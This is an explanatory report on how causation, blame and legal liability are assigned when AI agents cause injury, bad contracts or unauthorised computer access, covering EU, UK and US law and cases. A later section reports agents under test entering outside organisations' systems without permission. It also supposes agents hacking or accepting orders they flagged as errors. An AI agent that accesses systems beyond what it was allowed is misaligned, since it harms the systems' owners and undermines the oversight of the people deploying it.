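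The definition limits which changes are allowed so that not everything counts as a cause. The change must not prevent the outcome while the suspected cause stays in place, and the cause must not include anything unnecessary. The colour of the box doesn't count as a cause, because it makes no difference to the outcome at any combination of weight and speed.

In 2015 Halpern proposed a simpler version, in which an investigator may hold other events only at the values they actually had. The speed then has to stay high, so the wrong weight isn't a cause by itself. Changing both events together prevents the drop, so the two errors together are the cause and each is part of it. The practical result is much the same, because both agents need fixing.

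Which step caused a failure can depend on timing. If the controller log showed that the box had already slipped out before the arm sped up, the raised speed wouldn't have caused this drop, even though it would have caused one a moment later. A model that includes the time of the slip accounts for this, but only if timestamps from the controller and the scheduling software can be compared.

### Why each error counts for one half

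Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this definition into a measure in 2004. They count the smallest number of other changes, *k*, that would make the outcome depend on the event in question. The event's degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1)

and an event that isn't a cause scores 0. The drop depends on the wrong weight only after one other change, returning the speed to normal. So *k* = 1 and the wrong weight scores one half. The raised speed also scores one half, because it matters only after somebody corrects the weight.

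| Situation | Wrong weight | Raised speed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weight is wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Both errors occur, and either is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both errors occur, and the drop requires both | 1 | 1 |

An error scores one half when the outcome was one change away from depending on it. If three errors were each enough to cause the drop, each would score a third. The scores aren't shares of the damage, since they add up to two when the drop requires both errors.

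The scores also depend on what the investigator includes. Suppose the integrator could have fitted a sensor that weighs each box and stops the lift if the grip is too weak. Let *C* be 1 if that sensor is missing. The model becomes

*D* = *C* × max(*W*, *S*)

If the sensor had been installed, the robot wouldn't have dropped the box, whatever the agents did. The missing sensor therefore scores 1, while each agent's error still scores one half. An investigator who looked only at the agents' traces would have left out the missing sensor, because a trace doesn't list equipment that nobody installed.

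### Causal share is not blame

Two people can be equally responsible for causing an accident but deserve very different amounts of blame, because blame also depends on what each knew. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame therefore averages a person's degree of causal responsibility over the situations that person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each situation seemed.

Suppose the warehouse manager knew that the stock agent got one weight in five wrong, but left it connected to the robot. The production manager had good test results suggesting that the scheduling agent would wrongly raise the speed in only one lift in 1,000. Each manager would have a responsibility of 1 if only their own agent went wrong, and one half if both did. If both knew these rates and the errors are independent, their degrees of blame for any one lift are:

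- Warehouse manager: 0.2 × (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × ½) ≈ 0.2
- Production manager: 0.001 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½) = 0.0009

The warehouse manager's blame is over 200 times the other agent's, although both contributed equally to the drop. If the warehouse manager had never heard of the wrong weights and had no reason to check, the difference in blame could disappear.

Even this measure leaves out much of what people mean by blame, such as whose job it was to check the weights, or whether the warehouse manager had asked for a better agent and her director had refused. The integrator's missing sensor has the highest causal score, but the integrator may deserve little blame if it offered to fit one and the supplier turned it down to save money.

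## Establishing who pays for injury and damage

Suppose the box that slipped from the robot's gripper crushes the foot of a self-employed lorry driver collecting an order. He can't work for a year, and his lost earnings and treatment come to €100,000. One agent had recorded the wrong weight and another had raised the robot's speed. Either error alone would have made the box fall. To be compensated, he needs someone to sue, a legal ground and enough proof. The companies that pay him can then argue about how to split the cost.

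### Whom to sue, and on what ground

The driver can't sue either agent, because software isn't a legal person and owns nothing. He can sue the bracket supplier that ran the agents, the integrator that assembled the installation without a weighing sensor, or the companies that developed the agents. Injured people usually get compensation in one of four ways.

| Route | Who pays | What the injured person must show | The dropped box |
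|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who owed them care and was careless | A duty of care, carelessness, and foreseeable harm that resulted from it | The supplier kept using a stock agent that it knew got one weight in five wrong |
| Product liability | The manufacturer of a defective product or part | A defect, the harm and the link between them, but not carelessness | The robot lifted boxes without checking their weight |
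| Strict liability of a vehicle's keeper | The person or company that keeps the vehicle, usually through an insurer | That the vehicle's operation caused the harm | Doesn't apply to a fixed robot |
| Workers' compensation | The employer's insurer or a public fund | That the injury came from work | Covers the supplier's own staff, but not the driver |

The negligence claim against the supplier is strong because it concerns a human decision. The question is why the warehouse manager left the stock agent connected to the robot, and answering it doesn't require explaining why the agent wrote 6 kg instead of 8. A claim about the scheduling agent would be harder to prove, since the production manager had good test results for that agent.

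Employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability, and lawyers disagree about whether it could cover AI agents. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a paper on US law, suggests that courts could plausibly extend it to agents that act for their designers or users. English law seems to rule this out, because only a legal person can commit a wrong for which an employer is vicariously liable, and AI agents are not legal persons.

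### When the robot injures an employee

If the box hits a packer who works for the supplier, workers' compensation in most US states gives her medical care and part of her wages, commonly two-thirds, without her having to prove that anyone was careless. In return she can't sue her employer, except in narrow cases such as deliberate injury, and she gets nothing for pain. Germany's statutory accident insurance involves a similar exchange.

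An injured worker can still sue companies other than her employer. In 1979 a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, a worker who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. His family sued the robot's manufacturer, and in 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million.

This arrangement pays injured workers quickly, but it protects the company that knew about the wrong weights. The packer has to bring her claim against the integrator or a developer, who may have known much less.

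British employees can sue their employers, who must carry insurance for such claims. An employer also has a "non-delegable" duty to provide a safe system of work, meaning it can't pass the duty on to a contractor or a software company. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that a panel of English legal experts thinks such an employer is likely to be liable for harm from an AI system even if the employer wasn't careless in allowing its use.

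### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new rules count software as a product whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or as an online service. An agent's developer is therefore a manufacturer, as is an integrator that builds the agent into an installation. Free open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any business, but a company that puts it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product.

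A manufacturer can now be liable for defects that arise after the sale. If the scheduling agent works safely when sold but a later update from its developer makes it raise speeds too readily, the developer is liable for that defect because it still controlled the software. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product takes on the manufacturer's liability, much as it takes on the manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation.

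The most useful change for the lorry driver concerns evidence. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The defendant doesn't disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of harm.
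- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

A robot dropping boxes on people during normal work probably counts as an obvious malfunction. Once the injured person has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

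These rules matter for AI agents because even the best models find the step that caused a failure less than half the time. Disclosure may not help much against a company that kept no records, since it covers only evidence the company has. The driver would then have to rely on the presumptions about malfunction or complexity.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence looks weak when an agent invents a number, because developers have known for years that language models do this.

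Under the directive, people can claim compensation but companies can't. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not damage to property used only for business. The pump manufacturer therefore couldn't use it to recover the €4,000 it spent on unwanted brackets.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved this date forward by one day. A robot sold in 2025 stays under the old rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The German government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, but the country's courts must interpret existing law in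 line with it as far as they can.

### The view that English law already suffices

In July 2026 a group of judges, lawyers and academics published the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs the taskforce (UKJT), which the Ministry of Justice backs. Its statement doesn't bind courts, but judges will probably take it seriously because few AI cases have reached them. The statement covers unintended harm.

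Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains why UKJT concludes that English law can generally deal with such harm without a special regime for AI. AI can't be liable, so courts have to divide responsibility among the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. They can do this with contract and negligence law, as they have for earlier disruptive technologies. Contracts will mostly settle disputes between the supplier, the integrator and the developers. The lorry driver has no contract with any of them, so he would rely on negligence.

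The taskforce defines AI by its autonomy but still considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

The word "kind" matters because nobody could predict that the stock agent would write 6 kg for this box on this afternoon, but the supplier could easily foresee wrong weights. Asking whether the kind of error was foreseeable is a practical answer to the responsibility gap, but a weaker one when an agent does something of a type nobody has seen before. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) finds the same difficulty in US-style tort law, where an ordinary malfunction is easy to foresee but an AI system pursuing goals different from those people gave it is much harder to foresee.

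UKJT thinks that developers of general-purpose models are usually unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Whittaker, one of the experts the drafters consulted, writes in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a developer of a tool for one narrow purpose is more exposed. The stock agent's developer would therefore be easier to hold liable than the company whose language model the agent uses. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls such developers the "squeezed middle", because they may have to compensate customers without being able to recover anything from the model's developer.

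UKJT compares the developer of a deliberately misused AI model to a knife manufacturer, who isn't generally liable for a stabbing. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because a misused AI model could do much more widespread damage than a knife.

#### Causation with two errors

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) expects the but-for test to work in most AI cases. Under this test, an error is a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test gives the wrong answer when two agents each make an error that alone would have made a box fall. The box would still have fallen if either agent had avoided its error, so neither error counts as a cause.

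For some harms with several causes, courts accept that a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage. Mishcon de Reya explains that this applies where no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm. The principle doesn't quite fit here because each agent's error was sufficient. The driver would have another argument. In a 2021 insurance case, the UK Supreme Court recognised that the but-for test is inadequate when two hunters shoot the same hiker at once. Courts are unlikely to let both hunters escape liability, and the same reasoning would apply to two developers who each argue that the box would have fallen anyway.

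If he sues the supplier, he mostly avoids this difficulty. The supplier ran both agents, so he can ask what would have happened if it had taken proper care with both. He can make a similar argument against the integrator, because a weighing sensor would have stopped the lift whatever the agents did.

A claim can still succeed when records are missing. If a defendant failed to keep relevant information, a court may draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) also expects courts to consider experiments that run an AI system with different inputs or safeguards, which is similar to replaying a failed run.

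#### What the statement leaves open

Strict product liability in Britain comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which probably doesn't cover software supplied without a physical product. The Act covers a robot with an agent inside it, but probably not an agent that runs as an online service. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing this. For now, if the Act doesn't apply and nobody was careless, the injured person bears the loss.

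UKJT also acknowledges that courts may find it hard to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable without developing the law further, and it mentions systems of several agents, whose combined behaviour can be unpredictable. Its case is therefore persuasive on whether judges can find a legal basis for holding someone liable, but less so on whether injured people will be able to prove their claims. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, said in response to the draft that proof needed to become easier, as *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* reports. The final version's discussion of material contribution helps with that, but only in cases with several careless parties.

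### California bars one defence

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

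In the case of the box, the stock agent's developer couldn't deny liability on the grounds that the agent chose the number itself. It could argue that the supplier had ignored a known fault, or that nobody could have foreseen that the agent's weight figures would be used to set a robot's grip. The driver would still have to prove the rest of his claim.

The law's effect is probably modest, because courts wouldn't readily treat software as the responsible party anyway. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law may matter more in jury trials. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people gave the AI most of the blame when it chose how to reach a user's goal, and jurors who did the same might assign the user too little responsibility.

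Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

### Sharing the bill

Suppose a court finds three companies liable to the driver and divides the €100,000 by fault. It assigns 60% to the supplier, which knew about the wrong weights, and 20% each to the integrator and the stock agent's developer. In England and under the EU directive, the driver can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares. In some US states, each defendant pays only its own share.

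| Situation | Supplier pays | Integrator pays | Developer pays | Driver goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | €60,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 | €0 |
| The supplier pays the developer's share, but their contract lets it recover only €5,000 | €75,000 | €20,000 | €5,000 | €0 |
| The developer is bankrupt, and each company is liable for the whole loss | €75,000 | €25,000 | €0 | €0 |
| The developer is bankrupt, and each company is liable only for its own share | €60,000 | €20,000 | €0 | €20,000 |

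If the companies are jointly liable, the risk that one of them can't pay falls on the others, not on the driver. This seems fair because he had no say in choosing a developer. The integrator may reasonably complain that it has to pay €5,000 extra to cover for a developer that the supplier picked.

The contract cap shows why liability to the driver is a separate question from who finally bears the cost. The driver never agreed to the cap, so it can't reduce his compensation, but the supplier did, perhaps without considering that an error in a stock record could injure somebody.

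An English court could also lower the driver's damages to reflect his own share of the fault, for example if he had stepped past a barrier to look at his phone. UKJT says this partial defence applies in AI cases as it does in others.

### Driverless vehicles

Victims can often get compensation more simply under vehicle law, because insurance is already compulsory and some countries don't require proof of carelessness. The table compares the position of a pedestrian injured by a driverless car.

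| | Great Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays her first | The car's insurer | The keeper, normally through an insurer | The defendant who is found liable or settles, usually through an insurer |
| Does she have to prove carelessness? | No, if the car was driving itself and caused the accident | No | Usually she has to prove carelessness or a product defect |
| Whom can the payer pursue afterwards? | The manufacturer or anyone else responsible | The manufacturer or anyone else responsible | Other defendants, under rules that vary by state |

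The British insurer's duty to pay comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds that a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how a self-driving car drives before the car can use the roads. According to interface, a European policy group, the "user in charge", a person in the car who may have to take over, is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The authorised company instead faces regulatory penalties, such as fines or the loss of its authorisation.

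That immunity concerns criminal prosecution, while the 2018 Act deals with compensation. The immunity also wouldn't have covered a safety driver like Rafaela Vasquez, because Uber's car was a prototype under test. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

German law makes the keeper of any motor vehicle strictly liable for injuries from its operation, whether a person or software is driving. The main exception is an event entirely outside the keeper's control, such as a natural disaster. For automated driving, the law caps this strict liability at €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries, twice the usual limit. A victim who can prove carelessness can claim more. A driverless vehicle also needs a human technical supervisor who can shut it down remotely, and the keeper's insurance must cover that person.

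In the United States, liability rules differ by state, and most victims have to prove either negligence or a defect. A single company may own a robotaxi, operate it and have developed its software, in which case a pedestrian hit by the car doesn't have to work out which of several companies to sue. With a privately owned car, by contrast, the driver and the manufacturer usually blame each other.

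All three systems are better suited to collisions than to obstruction. If a stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, the patient would have to prove that the delay made his condition worse, which may be impossible if he was already very ill.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest US verdict on such a dispute concerns driver assistance rather than a driverless car. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, both of whom were standing beside the SUV.

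In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's share of about $129 million in total losses, because defendants in Florida generally pay only their own portion. McGee, who bore the other 67%, had settled separately. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. They make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

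Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car wasn't defective. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argue in their appeal brief that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Both arguments can be partly right, and the jury's division of fault suggests that it thought so.

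Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the court upholds liability, they want punitive damages limited to three times the compensation. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which business groups object to a legal duty to include features that aren't standard in cars.

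A single jury's decision shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when a human was obviously careless. It doesn't settle how courts will treat driverless cars, especially while an appeal is pending. A company that builds an agent for people to supervise should expect similar arguments about whether it led them to trust the agent too much.

### Whether the law should change

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that existing tort law, the law on compensating people for wrongs, can adapt to AI without being replaced, as it did to factories, cars and the internet. Judges can respond to actual cases, while the technology may change before legislators' rules for today's agents take effect.

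But two of those examples also support the other side, because the legal changes involved more than courts applying old principles to new facts. Legislators introduced workers' compensation because injured factory workers so often failed to win negligence claims. Cars led to compulsory insurance in many countries and to strict liability in Germany.

#### Strict liability

The main weakness of negligence is that it covers only harm caused by failing to take precautions a court can identify. An essay in the magazine Noema argues that under current US law, AI developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) told EU legislators that courts are badly placed to decide how much care was enough, because they know less about an AI system than its operator does.

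Suppose running the robot faster saves the supplier €20,000 a year but creates a one-in-four chance each year of an injury that costs a visitor €100,000. The average cost to visitors is €25,000 a year, so the higher speed does more harm than good. If injured visitors can't prove that the speed was careless, the supplier keeps the savings. If the supplier is strictly liable, it loses €5,000 a year on average and has a reason to slow the robot down.

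Strict liability can also discourage the use of machines that are safer than people. If Waymo's cars really have 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, imposing liability without proof of fault only for driverless cars could slow a change that saves lives. Germany avoids this by treating all motor vehicles alike. In a factory, the same approach would make the supplier strictly liable for its forklifts as well as its robots.

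#### Compulsory insurance

Strict liability does little for the lorry driver if the company that owes him money is bankrupt. Compulsory insurance addresses this problem, and insurers can charge less to companies that keep good records or cap the speed of their robots. The Law Commission (2025) points out that unclear liability makes suitable insurance harder to get, and that people who suffer uninsured harm may go without help or rely on public money.

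Insurers set premiums by estimating losses, and they have little experience with agents. One faulty update could also cause accidents at thousands of customers on the same day. Car insurers normally rely on most of their customers not crashing at once, so they might exclude such events or limit what they pay. A law could therefore cover machines and vehicles first, because insurers already have decades of accident records for them, and agents in general business software later.

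#### Treating agents like animals

Another proposal is based on the law on animals, which, like AI agents, act in ways their owners didn't choose. Under the traditional common-law rules, the keeper of a wild animal such as a tiger is strictly liable for injuries it causes, while the keeper of a domestic animal such as a dog is strictly liable only after learning that the particular animal is dangerous.

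Under a similar rule, the supplier would become strictly liable for the stock agent once it knew about the wrong weights, but not yet for the scheduling agent, which had good test results. The proposal's best feature is that the driver wouldn't have to explain how either agent worked.

An update can change an agent's behavior overnight, though, while a gentle dog usually stays gentle. A rule that makes companies liable only for dangers they knew about rewards them for not testing their agents, unless it also covers dangers they should have known about. Animals have no manufacturer, so the analogy provides little guidance on dividing the cost between a deployer and a developer.

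Strict liability backed by compulsory insurance has the better case for injuries from machines and vehicles. The driver can't negotiate with the supplier beforehand or examine its software, and the supplier can spread the cost across all the brackets it sells. The case is weaker for purely financial losses between companies, such as the 500 unwanted brackets, because the pump manufacturer and its supplier can decide in a contract who bears that risk and adjust the price to match.

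## Deciding who answers for an agent's contracts and unauthorised access

A contract can settle in advance who pays for 500 unwanted brackets. But agents also make contracts, sometimes with another company's agent and without anyone reading the terms, and the companies may then disagree about whether those contracts bind them. The law is less suited to dealing with an agent that enters another company's computers without permission, because legislators wrote most hacking offences for people who mean to break in.

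### When an agent's order binds a company

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if nobody at either company has seen the terms. When a company's AI agent places an order, the law therefore probably treats it as the company's own, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains.

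A company is unlikely to escape a contract by showing that its agent exceeded its instructions. When a human buyer exceeds her authority, her employer can sometimes disown the deal if the seller had no good reason to think she could make it. But US law generally treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and a company can't easily argue that its own instrument lacked authority. UETA's drafters anticipated programs that learn and change their own instructions, but left the courts to adapt the rules.

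In a 2024 case about advice rather than a contract, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to compensate him.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in the same year. Under the Model Law, a system's action is attributed according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. These rules become binding only when a legislature enacts them.

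### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known court decision on mistakes by trading programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market data. B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had entered for such cases, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software automatically bought ether at that price on behalf of customers whose loans it was closing out. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

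Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. A mistake by one side usually cancels a contract only if the other side knew about it, so the court had to decide what B2C2 knew when only its program had been trading. Four of the five judges looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, from when he wrote the program until the trades happened, because they reasoned that the program did only what he had told it to do. They found that when he set the price, he didn't believe that anyone who accepted it would be making a mistake, so B2C2 won its contract claim.

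Jonathan Mance disagreed and would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of them, and anyone who saw a price 250 times too high would recognise a fundamental error.

The majority's test works for a program like B2C2's because somebody typed in the number 10. It is harder to apply when a language model chooses the terms. The model's developer doesn't know about the deal, the integrator only connected the agent to the order system, and the deployer may have told it only to sell at a profit. None of them has a state of mind about the particular price. A court applying the test would nearly always find that nobody knew of the mistake, so the contract would stand however absurd its terms.

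A court could look at the agent's records instead. Suppose a sales agent wrote "this quantity is probably a typing error" and accepted the order anyway. It would be odd to ignore that note, but an agent's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of why it acted, and a seller could avoid having it used against them by not keeping it. Mance's test doesn't depend on such records, but it makes automated trades less certain, because a company that regrets a deal may claim afterwards that the error was obvious.

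### An order for 10,000 seals

Suppose that for three years the pump manufacturer has bought 1,000 rubber seals a month at €2 each. One month its purchasing agent orders 10,000 from the seal maker's sales agent, which accepts within two seconds. The bill is €20,000 instead of €2,000.

| Approach | What a court would ask | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| UETA | Did the manufacturer's program place the order? | Yes, so there is a contract unless the law on mistakes cancels it |
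| *Quoine* majority | Did whoever programmed the sales agent believe it would be accepting a mistaken order? | No, so the contract stands |
| Mance's dissent | Would a reasonable seller have recognised a fundamental error? | Uncertain, because the manufacturer might be stocking up |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Was the order one the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have expected, and should the seal maker have known that? | Uncertain, and harder for the manufacturer if its agent has made such errors before |

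The outcome could change if the order included the note "for 500 pumps, two seals each", because a reasonable seller would then see that the manufacturer needed 1,000 seals. The manufacturer would have a strong case under Mance's approach and a good one under the Model Law. It would probably still lose under the majority's test, because no human at the seal maker read the note.

A manufacturer bound by a contract doesn't always have to pay the full price. If it cancels before the seal maker has produced the extra 9,000 seals, the seal maker can usually claim only what it has lost. At a profit of €0.50 per seal, that would be €4,500 instead of the full €18,000.

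The two companies could avoid most of this by agreeing that any order above 2,000 seals needs confirmation from a named buyer. UETA gives such agreements some force, because a company that follows an agreed procedure for detecting errors can avoid the effect of an error that the other company would have caught if it had followed the procedure too. UETA also protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a program that gave no chance to correct it, but that wouldn't help the manufacturer, because its error came from a program.

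### What vendors' terms and insurance leave the deployer with

If the manufacturer has to pay for seals it doesn't need, it may want the agent's developer to cover the loss, but their contract may prevent that. The law firm Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers, which it doesn't name, has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. This is a second-hand account of one provider's terms, so it doesn't show that such clauses are standard.

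Suppose the manufacturer resells the 9,000 surplus seals at half price and loses €9,000. If a fault in the agent caused the order and the contract didn't limit liability, the manufacturer might recover the full loss from the developer. Many software contracts cap liability at the fees for the previous 12 months. If the manufacturer pays €6,000 a year, it could recover at most €6,000 and would bear the other €3,000. Under a "solely responsible" clause, it would probably recover nothing from the developer. It could still claim against the integrator if the integrator had promised to install a limit on order quantities.

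A vendor's indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, may protect the deployer less than it expects. These indemnities often cover claims that the software infringes somebody's copyright, but not losses from an agent's mistaken purchase. Some contracts also require the deployer to indemnify the vendor against outsiders' lawsuits over the deployer's use of the agent.

These terms can't limit an outsider's claim, just as the liability cap couldn't in the lorry driver's case. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court let a job applicant pursue a claim that a vendor of AI hiring software was liable for discrimination as the employers' agent.

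Insurance may not cover the loss. An ordinary general liability policy covers injury to other people and damage to their property, but not the policyholder's own bad purchases. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude harm from generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to add it, so two companies with otherwise similar policies may have very different cover.

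A deployer is most exposed when its contract makes it solely responsible for the agent and its insurance policy excludes what the agent does. It should read the two documents together before launch and check whether the exclusion applies only to AI-generated text and images or to any loss connected with AI. It should also check its cyber insurance, because many companies buy this to cover attacks on their own systems, and it may not cover their agent's access to someone else's.

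### Access that nobody intended

Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) describes how, that year, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered outside organisations' systems without permission. The main US hacking law, the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If an agent does this on its own, the company may not have intended the access, and the software isn't a person who could intend it.

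Mondaq suggests a way around this. One clause of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that a company was reckless if it disabled an agent's safeguards and left it a way to reach the internet. But recklessness in that clause applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

The precedents don't remove this difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But he had designed the program to enter other people's machines, so there was little doubt that he intended the access. In a 2021 case, a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote update that damaged a car. Porsche hadn't intended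 the damage, but it had sent the update on purpose. Both cases differ from one in which a company gives its agent a legitimate task and later learns that the agent broke into another company's system.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded that when Perplexity's shopping agent visited Amazon's site, the user was accessing Amazon's computers, not Perplexity. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser includes the agent. The agent runs in the browser on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The court lifted an order that had barred the agent from the site. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

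The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI assistant.

The decision is narrow. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The result might have been different if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly or the agent had acted without a user's request. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers, for its own tests, can't point to a separate user. Intent also remains an open question. Stockopedia reports that Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

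Some claims against developers don't depend on an intention to hack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about safety. Both allegations concern decisions that people made, so a court can examine them without deciding what an agent intended. An organisation whose system an agent has entered could also sue for negligence.

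### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill to deal with the problem of intent. The table compares current law with the bill, as summarised in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

| | CFAA today | With the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the agent | Liable if it intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Liable if it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking |
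| Company that built the agent | The same test, and building an agent isn't access | Liable if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place |
| Who can go to court | Federal prosecutors, and victims with losses of at least $5,000 | Also the US attorney general and state attorneys general, to block offences |

The penalties would be criminal as well as civil. Murphy said the bill "forces the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time".

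Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent gets into a part of a supplier's portal that is closed to customers. Today a prosecutor would struggle to show that the manufacturer intended it. Under the bill, the manufacturer would face liability if it knew the agent had done this before and let it carry on. It would probably not be liable if this was the first time and it had set sensible limits. The summary describes the agent as acting recklessly, but software can't be reckless in the legal sense. If the bill is worded the same way, courts would have to decide whose recklessness counts.

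The test for developers is stricter. Hawley had described his target as companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, but a developer can have "reason to know" of a risk it never noticed. Companies that build the strongest models test them for hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. Their cases would mostly depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable, which is close to the question in a negligence claim, although a conviction here could lead to prison.

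The main objection to the bill concerns criminal intent. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt* explains that criminal law normally requires a guilty state of mind because punishment is severe and reserved for blameworthy conduct. Keith's *Panel* (2026) reports that experts at a congressional event in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. They also raised harder cases, such as an open-source model modified by several parties, where someone may have removed the original publisher's safeguards.

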